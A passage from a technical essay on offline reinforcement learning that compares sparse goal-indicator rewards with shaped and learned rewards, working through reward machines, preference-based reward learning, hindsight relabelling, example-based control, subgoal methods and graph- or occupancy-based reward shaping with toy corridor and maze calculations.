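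This construction is called a reward machine, a small set of memory states with rules for moving between them and for giving rewards. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a class of reward machines that give a reward of 1 on entering a final state and 0 otherwise. Reward machines suit rewards that depend on an episode's history. According to *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), the labels that describe events must preserve enough of that history to determine the reward. For the orbit, the labels only need to identify which checkpoint the agent is at.

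The recordings do not contain the memory, but one can add it afterwards by replacing each recorded step with four copies, one for each value of the memory. This works because the memory follows a known rule and does not affect how the agent moves. *Reward Machines* (2020) uses such copies to learn more from each experience. The method in *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Formulas and Reward Machines* (2021) keeps a separate Q-function for each memory state and updates all of them from a single transition. In an offline dataset, copying also solves the coverage problem. If the recordings contain all eight counter-clockwise steps, the enlarged dataset contains every step of the lap with the right memory.

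Bootstrapping then stitches the recordings together. With a discount factor of 0.9, eight sweeps carry the reward once round the ring and give the start of the lap a value of 0.9⁷, or 0.478. Later sweeps add the rewards of later laps, and the value approaches 0.84. At cell 1 with the memory at 0, going counter-clockwise is worth 0.93 and going back is worth 0.76. The agent therefore circles the ring, although no recording contains even half a lap.

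With only two checkpoints, at cells 0 and 4, an agent that walks halfway round and returns the same way takes eight steps, the same as a lap, and earns the same reward. Using three or more checkpoints, each less than half a lap from the next, removes this tie because continuing in the same direction is then always the shortest way to the next one.

So an orbit does not require a shaped reward in principle, but in practice it may require one with some algorithms. At cell 3 with the memory at 2, no recording in either direction reaches the reward before it ends. AWR with observed returns therefore gives both directions the same weight, as it does at B in the eight-cell maze, and only an algorithm that bootstraps can learn from this indicator. A learned reward that scores each step of counter-clockwise motion avoids the problem, since even a short recording shows which direction is better. This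 may be one reason OPRL could teach orbits with AWR.

A reward of 1 at every checkpoint, not only at the end of the lap, would help AWR in the same way. The counter-clockwise recording then gets 1 on its next step from cell 3 with the memory at 2, and the others get 0. The *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* paper also adds automatic shaping to its reward machines because rewards of 0 and 1 are sparse.

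An even simpler reward, 1 for every counter-clockwise step, works perfectly in the ring. In an open maze, however, the agent could earn as much by making tiny circles near the centre as by touring the whole maze. Checkpoints in the four corners force it to go all the way round.

Of the other open-maze behaviours, staying near the top needs no memory, because a plain indicator can give a reward of 1 whenever the agent is in the upper part of the maze. For the "2" and the "Z", ordered checkpoints along the shape would work, with a reward at the last one. None of this is experimental evidence. In the real open maze, a lap takes many more than eight steps, recordings rarely pass through exactly the same position at the same velocity, and value errors could spoil the stitching. Shin and colleagues could have tested the approach by training an offline algorithm with checkpoints on the data they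 already had.

### Why learned rewards come out shaped

The Bradley-Terry formula as OPRL uses it assumes that people compare the total reward in each segment. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, argue that people rarely judge this way. In the five-state corridor, entering the goal, state 4, gives a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. A segment from state 0 to state 2 and a segment from state 2 to state 0 both have a total reward of zero, so the formula predicts that people will choose each equally often. Yet anyone who knows where the goal is would prefer the segment that approaches it.

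Knox and colleagues assume instead that people judge by regret, the amount by which the actions in a segment fall short of the best ones. The optimal advantage of an action is

A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s),

where Q\* and V\* are the values under the best policy. It is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. The regret of a segment is minus the sum of its advantages. In the corridor, steps forward have an advantage of 0, while the steps back from 2 and from 1 have −0.171 and −0.154. The segment that retreats therefore has a regret of 0.325 and the other has none.

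Suppose that people answer according to regret, but the algorithm assumes that they add up rewards. Both preference models sum a function of the state and action over each segment, and training fits that function to the answers. With enough data, the fitted function approximates the optimal advantage, and the algorithm then uses this function as a reward.

This reward is strongly shaped. In a deterministic environment, A\*(s, a) equals r + γV\*(s′) − V\*(s), which is the original reward with potential-based shaping that uses the true optimal value function as the potential. Knox and colleagues prove that using the exact optimal advantage as a reward preserves the set of optimal policies, whatever the discount factor in this second stage. A person who prefers segments that make progress therefore provides this shaping without having to choose a potential.

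A fitted advantage can be wrong by a constant. If both segments in a pair have the same length, the answers can't be used to detect this error, because adding 0.2 to the reward of every step raises both sums equally. But like any constant reward, the error can change behaviour when the agent can prolong or shorten the episode. In the corridor, with 0.2 added to every exact advantage, entering the goal from state 3 gives a reward of 0.2 and ends the episode. Pacing between states 3 and 2 forever gives a return of 1, so the agent never enters the goal.

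Knox and colleagues reduce this error by extending some segments past the end of an episode with steps that stay in the final state and give no reward. The comparisons then fix the fitted function at zero after the episode ends. In small random grid worlds with simulated regret-based answers, this brought the highest fitted advantage in each state closer to zero and improved the policies learned from it. Q-learning also learned faster from the fitted advantage than from the true reward. Choosing the action with the highest fitted advantage, without any reinforcement learning, did better still.

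Regret may explain how human answers produced a useful reward for OPRL's orbits. It does not explain OPRL's results on the D4RL tasks, where simulated answers were based on the total true reward, which in Maze2D already depends on distance to the goal. OPRL's networks also take only the state as input, so they cannot represent the advantage of an action exactly. In the open maze, the state includes velocity, which shows the agent's direction and may be a close enough substitute for the action. The modified CartPole avoids the problem with the constant because every episode lasts 200 steps.

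In the shortened corridor, where the goal is missing from the data, a person who knows about the goal still prefers segments that move forwards, and so does an agent that chooses the recorded action with the highest fitted advantage. But on these recordings, a perfectly fitted advantage is only potential-based shaping. If an offline algorithm uses it as a reward and bootstraps to convergence, the preference for moving forwards cancels out, as it did when the potential was the true value function.

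An imperfect fit would not cancel exactly, and AWR on short recordings would keep some of the preference. The cancellation is still a reason to take the direct approach that Knox and colleagues recommend for preferences based on regret. OPRL's tasks do not test this, because none of them clearly places the goal outside the data. The orbit recordings seem to contain all the pieces of the orbits, and the CartPole recordings contain many upright states.

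### Later methods and the limits of the data

Later work has found OPRL's choice of questions to be a weak spot. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, point out that networks may disagree about rewards in parts of the environment that a good policy never visits. Their method trains a value function for each learned reward and picks the pair of trajectories for which the value functions differ most about the comparison:

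|(Vᵢ(τ₁) − Vⱼ(τ₁)) − (Vᵢ(τ₂) − Vⱼ(τ₂))|,

where τ₁ and τ₂ are the trajectories and i and j refer to two of the value functions. It also lowers the discount factor for transitions whose Q-values vary most, which limits the damage from errors in the learned reward.

With only 10 questions per task, OPRIDE averaged 65.3 on ten Meta-World tasks and OPRL averaged 30.4. On AntMaze, the averages were 56.8 and 27.1. A separate test on seven Meta-World tasks varied only how OPRIDE chose its questions. Choosing them by disagreement beat choosing them at random on three tasks and lost on four, while OPRIDE's own rule beat both on all seven. Together with the pilot study, this suggests that disagreement contributed little to OPRL's results when questions were few.

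A poorly learned reward can also be worse than none. On the Meta-World task of pushing an object past a wall, an agent trained with zero reward scored 81.9, compared with 7.4 for OPRL and 102.2 for OPRIDE. On the sweeping task, the scores were 29.0, 6.8 and 78.5, respectively. Pessimism and the data were enough to reach much of OPRIDE's score on the pushing task, which a comparison with only OPRL would hide.

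Other researchers have studied how a single preference between two segments should affect the rewards of their steps. In *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024) give the example of a gamble. A risky action leads to a good state 10% of the time and to a bad state otherwise, while a safe action always leads to a neutral state. If a lucky gamble beats the safe action in two labelled pairs and an unlucky gamble loses to it in only one, the usual model assigns the risky action a higher reward than the safe one, although the gamble is bad on average.

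Their remedy is to let a step's reward depend on what happened next in the segment. When labelling the dataset, the method averages the reward over the likely futures after that step, using probabilities learned from the unlabelled recordings. Since 90% of gambles end badly, the reward of the risky action falls. This averaging could be a drawback for an unseen behaviour. Trips that have completed a quarter of an orbit may usually turn off somewhere else, in which case the average would contain little information about what would happen if the agent kept circling.

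*Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives more weight to the steps in a segment that resemble steps in expert demonstrations. This makes good use of demonstrations where they exist, but there may be none for a behaviour that nobody has carried out. *PrefO2O* (2026) transfers preferences from earlier tasks to a new one, so nobody has to label the new task. As its full title indicates, it moves from offline to online learning, so it falls outside the purely offline problem.

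Some methods do not use a separate reward model. Kang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reward*, regard a single reward value per step as a bottleneck for complicated tasks. Their algorithm summarises each recorded trajectory as a vector z and trains a policy to reproduce that trajectory when given z. It then uses the preferences to find the vector z\* that best describes what people want, and runs the policy with it. For a full orbit, z\* would have to describe something that no recorded trajectory did, so the method would have to generalise between the vectors of shorter trips.

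Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, first learn where different policies lead, before anyone specifies a task. Two networks, F and B, are trained so that the product F(s, a, z)·B(s′) estimates how much discounted time the agent will spend in s′ if it takes action a in s and then follows the policy labelled z. Preferences then select z through

P(A preferred to B) = exp(z·b_A) / (exp(z·b_A) + exp(z·b_B)),

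where b_A and b_B are the averages of B(s) over the two segments. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with z·B(s) in the role of the reward, up to a scaling factor. The method, FB-PbRL, also adjusts both networks while it searches for z.

The recordings in this study came from an agent exploring without any task reward, so they are more relevant here than recordings of experts. With 2,000 simulated comparisons per task, FB-PbRL averaged 763 and OPRL averaged 254 on four tasks with a simulated walker. On four tasks where a point must reach a corner of a square, FB-PbRL averaged 571 and OPRL averaged 338.

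Better use of preferences stops helping at one of those corners, the bottom-right. FB-PbRL scored 927 and OPRL 558 for the top-left corner, but they scored only 6 and 53 for the bottom-right, where the best of the other preference methods reached 78. The paper attributes its method's failure mainly to uneven coverage, since the recordings rarely cover that part of the square, and partly to the limited information in short segments. Methods that received true rewards for 10,000 transitions also did poorly there, with a best score of 236.

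The theory behind OPRIDE separates the two shortages. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its bound on how far the learned policy falls short of the best one is

√(C / (N(1 − γ)²)) + √(d / (K(1 − γ))),

where N is the size of the dataset, K is the number of questions, d measures how complicated the possible reward functions are, and C measures how badly the data cover the best policy. The bound applies to an idealised version of the algorithm. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also proves a guarantee for learning from preferences, and it too depends on coverage. Raising K from 10 to 1,000 makes the second term of the OPRIDE bound ten times smaller and leaves the first as it was. If C is infinite, the bound guarantees nothing, however many questions a person answers.

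## Methods that learn from a goal indicator without shaping it

There is a case for keeping the goal indicator as the reward and improving the learning method instead. The indicator is easy to write, and an agent can earn it only by reaching the goal. When an indicator fails on data that do contain the goal, the cause is usually the learning method. The algorithm may use only the returns observed in the data, or its value errors may be larger than the small differences in value between states far from the goal.

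### Turning a miss into a success

Suppose an agent in the five-state corridor sets out for state 4 but walks from state 0 to state 3 and stops. Under the indicator for state 4, every step has zero reward. But the recording still shows how to reach state 3, and its first two steps show how to reach state 2. Hindsight relabelling uses this information by treating a state the agent reached as if it had been the goal.

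The method needs a policy and a value function that take the goal g as an extra input, so V(s, g) is the value of state s for an agent heading to g. Each recorded step goes into the training data several times, with a different goal each time. The reward is 1 if the step enters that goal and 0 otherwise.

| Recorded step | Goal 4 (intended) | Goal 3 | Goal 2 | Goal 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
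| 1 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 2 to 3 | 0 | 1 | – | – |

The failed recording now supplies six useful examples: three steps on the way to state 3, two on the way to state 2 and one on the way to state 1. A recording of n steps that never revisits a state supplies n(n + 1)/2 of them. Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced the technique in 2017 as hindsight experience replay. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (Yang and Pajarinen, 2025) credits it with extracting useful skills from trajectories that would otherwise have no reward.

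The column for goal 4 stays at zero however often one relabels, because relabelling changes the goal attached to a step but not its states, and none of those is state 4. A neural network trained on goals 1 to 3 might still predict that going forwards leads to state 4, but this prediction could not be checked against the recordings.

One could instead send the agent to state 3, the recorded state nearest to the goal. Relabelling trains the agent well to reach it. However, choosing state 3 requires knowing that it is the nearest, and a reward based on distance would encode the same knowledge.

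### Goals from other recordings

Relabelling a recording only with its own states does not stitch recordings together. If one recording runs from state 0 to state 2 and another from state 2 to state 4, no step of the first gets 4 as its goal, so training a table of values never updates V(0, 4), the value of state 0 for goal 4.

The usual solution is to draw goals at random from the whole dataset and bootstrap. For goal 4, value then spreads from the second recording to the first, as it did with a single fixed goal. With random goals and bootstrapping, hindsight relabelling can therefore handle a goal that appears in the data even if no single recording contains a full path to it.

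Random goals produce many useless examples. The two recordings contain four steps and five possible goals, which makes 20 combinations. In six of them, the goal is a state behind the agent, but no recorded step goes backwards. Yang and Pajarinen describe a worse case, in which the states in a recording lead only to later states of the same recording, so nearly every random goal is out of reach.

Some combinations of methods make the policy worse even when the goal is reachable. In the eight-cell maze, one recording turns north at C into a dead end. If the algorithm labels that step with goal G and keeps its policy close to the recorded actions, it pulls the policy towards that wrong turn.

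Yang and Pajarinen train a classifier to identify reachable goals and sample those goals more often. Hindsight relabelling supplies combinations of state and goal that are certainly reachable, which serve as positive examples. Random combinations are left unlabelled, because a path that joins several recordings may lead to the goal, and treating every random combination as a failure would penalise such paths. Training assumes that a fixed fraction of the random combinations are reachable. It estimates the loss on the unreachable ones by subtracting the reachable ones' estimated contribution from the loss on the whole random sample.

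The classifier's only input is the learned Q-value. The goal indicator is either 0 or −1, so the Q-value is roughly minus the number of steps to the goal. Across six simulated manipulation tasks, the new sampling method improved on ordinary offline algorithms, by nearly 50% in the best case. However, it could neglect the longest joined paths, because a distant goal may look unreachable until the Q-values are accurate.

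### Examples of success from outside the recordings

Hindsight relabelling takes its goals from the recordings, whereas *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, which Shin and colleagues cite as the alternative to a shaped reward, has the user supply them. To teach a robot to open a door, the user provides observations of open doors. The user does not need to know how the robot could open a door, and may have opened the doors with two hands even if the robot has only one arm.

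The method, recursive classification of examples (RCE), has two sets of data: the success examples s\* and ordinary transitions. It trains a classifier C(s, a) to predict whether action a in state s will lead to success later. Training maximises

(1 − γ) · E[log C(s\*, a)] + E[γw · log C(s, a) + log(1 − C(s, a))],

where the first average is over the success examples and the second is over the transitions. The weight

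w = C(s′, a′) / (1 − C(s′, a′))

comes from the classifier's own prediction at the next step, with a′ chosen by the current policy. The first term raises C at the success examples, and the last term lowers it at every recorded step. The middle term raises it again wherever the next state already looks promising, which is how success spreads backwards through the data.

With exact training, the ratio C/(1 − C) equals the discounted probability of future success and satisfies

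ratio(s, a) = (1 − γ) · p(success | s) + γ · ratio(s′, a′),

averaged over what may happen next. Suppose that every success example is state 4 of the corridor, that state 4 always counts as success, and that the agent stays there once it arrives. At γ = 0.9 the ratio in state 4 is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1. In states 3 and 2 it is 0.9 and 0.81. The classifier itself outputs 0.5, 0.47 and 0.45, so even a finished task scores only one half.

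These ratios are ordinary values for a goal indicator multiplied by 1 − γ. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* proves that, when values are stored in a table, the expected updates match value iteration with the reward (1 − γ) · p(success | s), though the algorithm never has to compute that reward. Like other bootstrapping methods, RCE can therefore find a path that no single recording contains.

### How the user chose the examples

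Success examples alone do not determine how likely a state is to solve the task. By Bayes' rule,

p(success | s) = p(s | success) · p(success) / p(s),

where p(s) is how often the user visited the state, successfully or not. Nobody records that, so RCE assumes that the user visited each state as often as it occurs in the transitions.

The paper's example of what can go wrong is a robot that puts things away. The person who collected the examples mostly used a shelf at eye level, while the robot's recordings mostly show the bottom shelf. Suppose the examples are split evenly between the two shelves, and eye-level states make up 1% of the recordings and bottom-shelf states 5%. The formula then makes the eye-level shelf five times as likely to count as success, although both shelves are acceptable and the higher one may be much harder for the robot to reach.

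The paper also considers the worst case over all possible visit frequencies. An imagined adversary gives extra weight to the success examples that the policy rarely reaches, so the best response is to reach all of them. Optimising for this worst case is equivalent to minimising the difference between the distribution of states the policy visits and that of the success examples, as measured by the squared Hellinger distance.

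If the goal is absent from the transitions, p(s) is zero there and the assumption fails. The update also fails. If the recordings never enter state 4, the examples still raise C there, but no recorded step has state 4 as its next state, so w never reflects that high value. In the shortened corridor with the step back from 3 to 2, the ratios in states 0 to 3 all shrink to zero. The examples show what success looks like but not how to reach it. A neural network may give a high score to states that resemble the examples, but this helps only if resemblance reliably indicates how far a state is from the goal.

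### What RCE showed, and with which data

The theory in *Replacing Rewards with Examples* treats both datasets as fixed, but the main experiments used an agent that kept collecting new data. They covered seven simulated manipulation tasks with 200 success examples each. RCE did better than every competing method on all seven. None of the others made any progress on hammering a nail or picking an object from a bin. RCE needed only about 20 examples for pushing an object and one for opening a drawer.

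The paper does include one run without new data, on a toy navigation task with two groups of success states. The agent trained on a fixed, uniform set of transitions headed straight for the nearer group. When it collected new data as it learned, it visited both groups, because frequently visited states became common in the data and so counted for less. RCE's results are therefore good evidence that an agent can learn from examples of success, but they tell us almost nothing about whether it can do so offline.

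Hatch, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) addressed the offline problem in *Contrastive Example-Based Control*, noting that nobody had yet adapted updates like RCE's to offline learning. They compared their method with ORIL and PURL, which train a reward classifier on the examples, label the recordings with it and then run an offline algorithm. ORIL and PURL fit Shin and colleagues' description of a goal classifier much better than RCE does.

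Their own method, LAEO (learning to achieve examples offline), learns no reward. It trains a function f(s, a, s_f) to tell states that came later in the same recording from states drawn at random. With perfect training,

f(s, a, s_f) = log p(s_f later | s, a) − log p(s_f),

so exp(f) is 4 if taking action a in s makes s_f four times as common in the discounted future as it is in the data overall. The average of exp(f) over the success examples is then the Q-value of the recorded behaviour, up to a constant. The policy maximises this while also imitating the recorded actions.

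LAEO matched or beat both competitors on six simulated tasks. Its lead was largest on opening a window and on pushing a block, whether its input was positions or images. When pushing the block using images, LAEO did as well with one success example as with 200. When the gripper hid the block from the camera, LAEO succeeded in 51.9% of attempts and ORIL in 33.9%.

All of these recordings included complete successes, which made up 45 to 50% of trajectories in the main datasets and 8 to 12% in the harder ones. This matters because LAEO does not bootstrap, so with a table it cannot distinguish east from north at B in the eight-cell maze, just like AWR with observed returns. Hatch and colleagues acknowledge that their method improves on the recorded behaviour only once and may miss the best policy. Its networks might connect similar states across recordings, but these experiments did not test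 that ability separately.

A further test is more relevant to repurposing old data. A model trained only on recordings of closing a drawer was given a success example for each of six tasks, such as opening the drawer, closing it halfway or moving the arm to a particular place. It achieved some success on all six, whereas random actions achieved none. The recordings were useful for tasks they weren't made for, as long as they contained the necessary movements.

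### Choosing among nearer subgoals

HIQL (Park et al.) reduces the damage from value errors by never comparing neighbouring states for a distant goal. It learns one value function V(s, g) from an indicator that is either 0 or −1, and extracts two policies from that function.

The high-level policy chooses a subgoal. It imitates the recordings, in the sense that the state k steps later in the same recording serves as the subgoal to copy, with the weight

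exp(β(V(sₜ₊ₖ, g) − V(sₜ, g))).

The low-level policy imitates the recorded action with the weight

exp(β(V(sₜ₊₁, sₜ₊ₖ) − V(sₜ, sₜ₊ₖ))).

So the first comparison is between states k steps apart, whose values differ more, and the second uses a goal only k steps away, for which values are more accurate.

In their corridor without discounting, the probability that the two policies together choose the wrong direction is at most

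Φ(−√2 / (σ√((T/k)² + 1))) + Φ(−√2 / (σ√(k² + 1))),

where T is the distance to the goal and σ the relative size of the value errors. With T = 100 and errors of 5%, a policy that compares neighbouring states goes wrong 39% of the time. With subgoals 10 steps away, the bound is 0.5%. With subgoals 2 or 50 steps away it is 29%, because one of the two comparisons is then nearly as hard as the original one.

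Park and colleagues tested the explanation in mazes that the agent sees as images. For goals at least 50 steps away in mazes it had not trained on, HIQL chose the correct action 59.9% of the time, compared with 47.5% for a single policy based on the same kind of value function. Results varied by about ten percentage points between training runs.

HIQL still learns its value function one step at a time, so subgoals do not correct that function's errors. In the long corridor, with a discount factor of 0.99 and value errors of 0.05%, neighbouring states became indistinguishable at about 300 steps from the goal. At that distance, a subgoal 50 steps ahead is worth 3.2 more than the current state, which is easy to detect. At 1,000 steps it is worth only 0.003 more, far less than the error of 0.05. Subgoals therefore extend the limit to about 710 steps.

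Neither the value function nor the high-level policy needs recorded actions, so HIQL can also learn from videos. However, without actions, the value function cannot separate the effects of an agent's choices from those of chance. If a gust of wind once carried an agent to the goal, the value function assigns values as if the agent could make that happen again. Park and colleagues accept this bias and note that it disappears in deterministic environments.

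HIQL learns its values by bootstrapping, so it can stitch recordings together. It does not help when the goal is absent from the recordings, because the subgoals it learns to propose are states that some recording reached. *Efficient Hierarchical Implicit Flow Q-learning for Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes how the two policies generate their outputs but keeps this design, so it has the same limit.

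### Carrying values several steps at a time

Multi-step returns work on the value function itself. The algorithm adds up n recorded rewards before it bootstraps:

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₜ₊ₙ).

In a corridor of 1,000 steps, a one-step method has to copy the goal's value backwards 1,000 times, while a 50-step method has to copy it only 20 times. If every copy adds an error e in the same direction, then at γ = 0.99 the errors add up to almost 100e for the one-step method and about 2.5e for the 50-step method. RCE uses a mixture of one-step and ten-step predictions, and its pushing and drawer-opening results were much worse without the mixture.

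*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) distinguishes multi-step returns, which shorten the distance over which values must be propagated, from subgoals, which shorten the distance over which the policy must plan. In its offline experiments, each brought large gains, but on different tasks, and combining them worked best.

Multi-step returns have the drawback of including whatever the recorded agent did next. At B in the eight-cell maze, one-step updates give going east the higher value. Two-step updates shorten the distance, but the only recording that went east from B led into the dead end E, so they give both actions a value of 0 and lose the stitching.

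*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* makes the point in general.

The 2026 paper shows that learning from fixed-length segments can make the best policy indistinguishable from worse ones, even in simple deterministic environments with unlimited data. It presents this result as a limit on when shorter horizons are safe and does not dispute that they often help.

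When the data contains the goal, multi-step returns therefore work better if good recordings run for long stretches than if the path has to switch recordings often. If no recording contains the goal, every reward is the same, so the sum of n rewards is also the same everywhere.

### Contrasting successes with failures

A more radical option is to drop the value function. Qiu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Based Policy Optimization from Sparse-Reward Offline Dataset*, argue that value estimates learned from sparse rewards and limited data become too high in parts of the environment that the data covers poorly. They build on contrastive preference learning, which trains the policy directly from comparisons between two behaviours by making the actions in the preferred one more probable relative to those in the other.

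This method learns from preferences without asking a person any questions. It treats successful demonstrations as preferred behaviour and failures in the dataset as rejected behaviour. It also generates synthetic behaviour outside the data and rejects that too, which serves the same purpose as pessimism in other algorithms. Qiu and colleagues report that it learns faster and reaches substantially better final performance than earlier methods on difficult sparse-reward benchmarks.

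The method needs successful demonstrations, so it addresses a different question from the one Shin and colleagues raised. In the corridor with one recording from 0 to 2 and another from 2 to 4, neither recording goes all the way from 0 to the goal, so the method has no successful recording to prefer. The second could count as a success because it ends at the goal, but it provides no information about what to do in states 0 and 1. If the goal is absent from the data, every recording counts as a failure.

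### When the behaviour is not a state

Hindsight relabelling and HIQL can only train a policy to reach states, so they can teach it to orbit only if the state also records progress around the lap. Multi-step returns work with any reward but don't help in choosing one. The contrastive method can in principle train a policy to favour one way of moving over another, but only after someone has demonstrated the preferred way.

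Success examples are more flexible than their name suggests. Hatch and colleagues assume that the reward of a state is proportional to

p\*(s) / p(s),

where p\*(s) is its share of the success examples and p(s) its share of the recordings. Read in reverse, this means that a user can express any non-negative reward on recorded states by choosing how often each one appears among the examples. For an orbit, the user could pick out all recorded states in which the robot is moving counter-clockwise. The ratio is then constant for those states and zero for the rest.

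The same trick can produce a shaped reward. If all cells of the eight-cell maze appear equally often in the recordings, a set of examples with 100 copies of G, 37 of D, 14 of C, 5 of B and 2 of A reproduces the distance-based reward exp(−d) along the corridor. By choosing how many copies of each cell to include, the user grades the steps on the way to the goal.

In a test in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, RCE failed when the success examples came from all stages of expert demonstrations instead of only from the end. A likely reason is that early steps then counted as successes too, whereas a useful shaped reward would rank them below later ones.

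## Direct comparisons of sparse and shaped rewards

Results from methods that keep the goal indicator as the reward show how well it can work, but not whether a shaped reward would have worked better. To compare the two directly, one can train the same algorithm on the same dataset with each reward. Few studies do exactly this, and most change some other setting along with the reward.

### One dataset, three rewards

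In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) came close to a direct comparison. In their simulation, a point moves around a plane with a goal region in the middle. They recorded 100 random walks of 400 steps, biased towards the top right, and combined this dataset with three rewards. The sparse reward is 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere. The dense reward is also 1 inside the region but decays gradually with straight-line distance outside it. The third, called the "ring of fire", is 1 in the goal region, −1 in a ring around it and 0 everywhere else.

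Their main interest was return-conditioned supervised learning. Such an algorithm imitates the recorded actions, but it takes the return of the recording as an extra input, and the user then asks for a high return. With unlimited data it chooses action a in state s with probability

β(a|s) · P(g|s, a) / P(g|s),

where β is the recorded behaviour and g is the return that the user asks for. If no recording achieved g, the formula divides zero by zero.

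Neither the decision transformer nor RvS, a simpler algorithm of the same kind that uses only the present state, achieved a positive return with the ring of fire. Both still struggled with the sparse reward but did well with the dense reward, though not as well as IQL. TD3+BC, a simpler algorithm that combines bootstrapping with imitation, could become unstable in training because the walks do not cover the whole plane. Behaviour cloning learns the same policy in all three cases.

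To see why the ring does so much damage, suppose a walk spends 20 steps in the ring and 5 in the goal region. Its undiscounted return is 5 with the sparse reward and −15 with the ring. A walk that never comes near the goal has a return of 0 either way, so with the ring, the recordings with the highest returns are the ones that avoid the goal. An algorithm that bootstraps, however, can value each step separately. At a discount factor of 0.99, staying in the goal region forever is worth 100, and having to cross a ring three steps wide first lowers this only to about 94. The agent should therefore cross, even if crossing lowered the return of every recorded walk that did so.

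The ring of fire is a shaped reward by the definition used here, but it made learning harder. Return-conditioned algorithms depend on how often the data contain a high return, and adding detail to the reward can make high returns more or less common. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example with only four states in which such an algorithm needs about 10^(H/2) recordings, where H is the length of an episode, or about ten billion recordings for a 20-step episode. Bootstrapping only needs the data to cover the individual transitions.

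They also tested stitching, with the sparse reward and a wall that limited the routes to the goal. In the easier dataset, some recordings went upwards from the start and others from the left side to the goal. RvS did almost as well as the bootstrapping algorithms, apparently because it followed the recorded behaviour upwards until it met the second group of recordings. The decision transformer failed because its input includes the history, and no recording with that history turned towards the goal. RvS also failed in the harder dataset, which added a third group of recordings that went from the start to the right. This fits the maze of eight cells, where observed returns could not break the tie at B.

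The dense reward therefore helped algorithms that learn from whole returns. The experiment is weaker evidence about algorithms that bootstrap. It also used only three seeds and the best of several settings for each algorithm. The agents' scores are returns under the reward being tested, so a high score with the dense reward may partly reflect time spent near the goal rather than in it.

### Distances from a graph of the recordings

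Straight-line distance is a good guide in an open plane but not in a maze. *Learning Goal-Conditioned Policies Offline with Self-Supervised Reward Shaping* (Mezghani, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2023) instead estimates distances from the recordings. Its method, Go-Fresh, first trains a network R(s, s′) to predict whether s′ comes at most a few steps after s in the same recording. The order of the states matters because an agent may be able to get from s to s′ but not back.

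The second stage builds a graph whose nodes are recorded states. To keep the nodes spread out, it adds a state only if R is below ½ in both directions between that state and every existing node. For each recorded transition from s to s′, it draws an edge that starts at the node from which s is easiest to reach and ends at the node that is easiest to reach from s′.

The reward for arriving in s′ with goal g is

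r = −(L(s′, g) + 1 − R(s′, g)),

where L counts the edges on the shortest path through the graph. The other two terms measure distance at close range, where the graph is too coarse.

Suppose the five-state corridor has recordings from 0 to 2 and from 2 to 4, and R outputs 1 for states at most one step ahead and 0 for all others. The graph has nodes 0, 2 and 4, joined in that order. For goal 4, the reward is −3 for arriving in state 0, −2 for arriving in 1 or 2, and 0 for arriving in 3 or 4. If a third recording steps back from 1 to 0, AWR with observed returns now compares −2 for going forwards with −3 for going back. At β = 1 it goes forwards 73% of the time, whereas with the goal indicator it chose between the two at random. The graph joins the first two recordings before the policy learns anything, so even an algorithm that cannot stitch gets some of the benefit of stitching.

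The example also shows a weakness, because states 3 and 4 earn the same reward, though a trained network outputs graded probabilities that should usually separate them. Another weakness is that when the graph is disconnected, Mezghani and colleagues join the pieces where R is highest, so the reward may direct the agent across a gap that no recording crosses.

Experiments on three simulated tasks compared Go-Fresh with sparse-reward hindsight relabelling. The first task used a U-shaped maze with four rooms and a dataset of 10,000 trajectories, each with 1,000 random actions. Go-Fresh did better overall, and the difference was largest for goals far from the start. Actionable Models, an offline method that extends relabelling with values for more distant goals, reached goals only in the first room. Go-Fresh also did better on a task in which a simulated walker adopts yoga poses. In the third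 task, a robot arm had to push a puck and then place its hand. Sparse relabelling positioned the puck about as accurately as Go-Fresh, but the hand less precisely.

Without the graph, using rewards from R alone, the agent did slightly better near the start of the maze but worse in the far rooms. Ignoring the direction of the graph's edges lowered the success rate by 11%. In the yoga task, an undirected graph implied that the walker could flip backwards onto its head, while the directed graph first led it back onto its legs.

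Mezghani and colleagues call the comparison with relabelling "apples-to-apples", but the methods differed in more than their rewards. Go-Fresh used a discount factor of 0.90 or 0.95, while the sparse methods used 0.99. The learning rates also differed, and Go-Fresh added training examples along the shortest paths. Separate settings are reasonable, since a discount factor of 0.90 scales a sparse reward 100 steps away by about 0.00003, but they mean the results don't isolate the effect of the reward. All the methods also used soft actor-critic, which has no pessimism, and an algorithm designed for offline learning might have made better use of the sparse reward.

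### Rewards from predicted futures

Occupancy Reward Shaping (ORS), the method of Venugopal and colleagues, replaces the graph with a model of where the recorded behaviour leads. The model learns the occupancy measure

d(s⁺|s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₖ γᵏ⁻¹ P(the agent is in s⁺ after k steps),

where k starts at 1 and the agent follows the recorded behaviour after taking action a in s. In practice this is a generative network that turns random noise into samples of future states. It learns partly by bootstrapping, so its predictions can pass from one recording into another.

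The reward is minus the average squared straight-line distance between those future states and the goal:

r(s, a, g) = −E‖s⁺ − g‖².

For a single goal state, this average equals the squared Wasserstein-2 distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. A goal-conditioned version of IQL, which bootstraps, then learns from this reward instead of the indicator.

The reward satisfies

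r(s, a, g) = −(1 − γ)‖s′ − g‖² + γ r(s′, a′, g),

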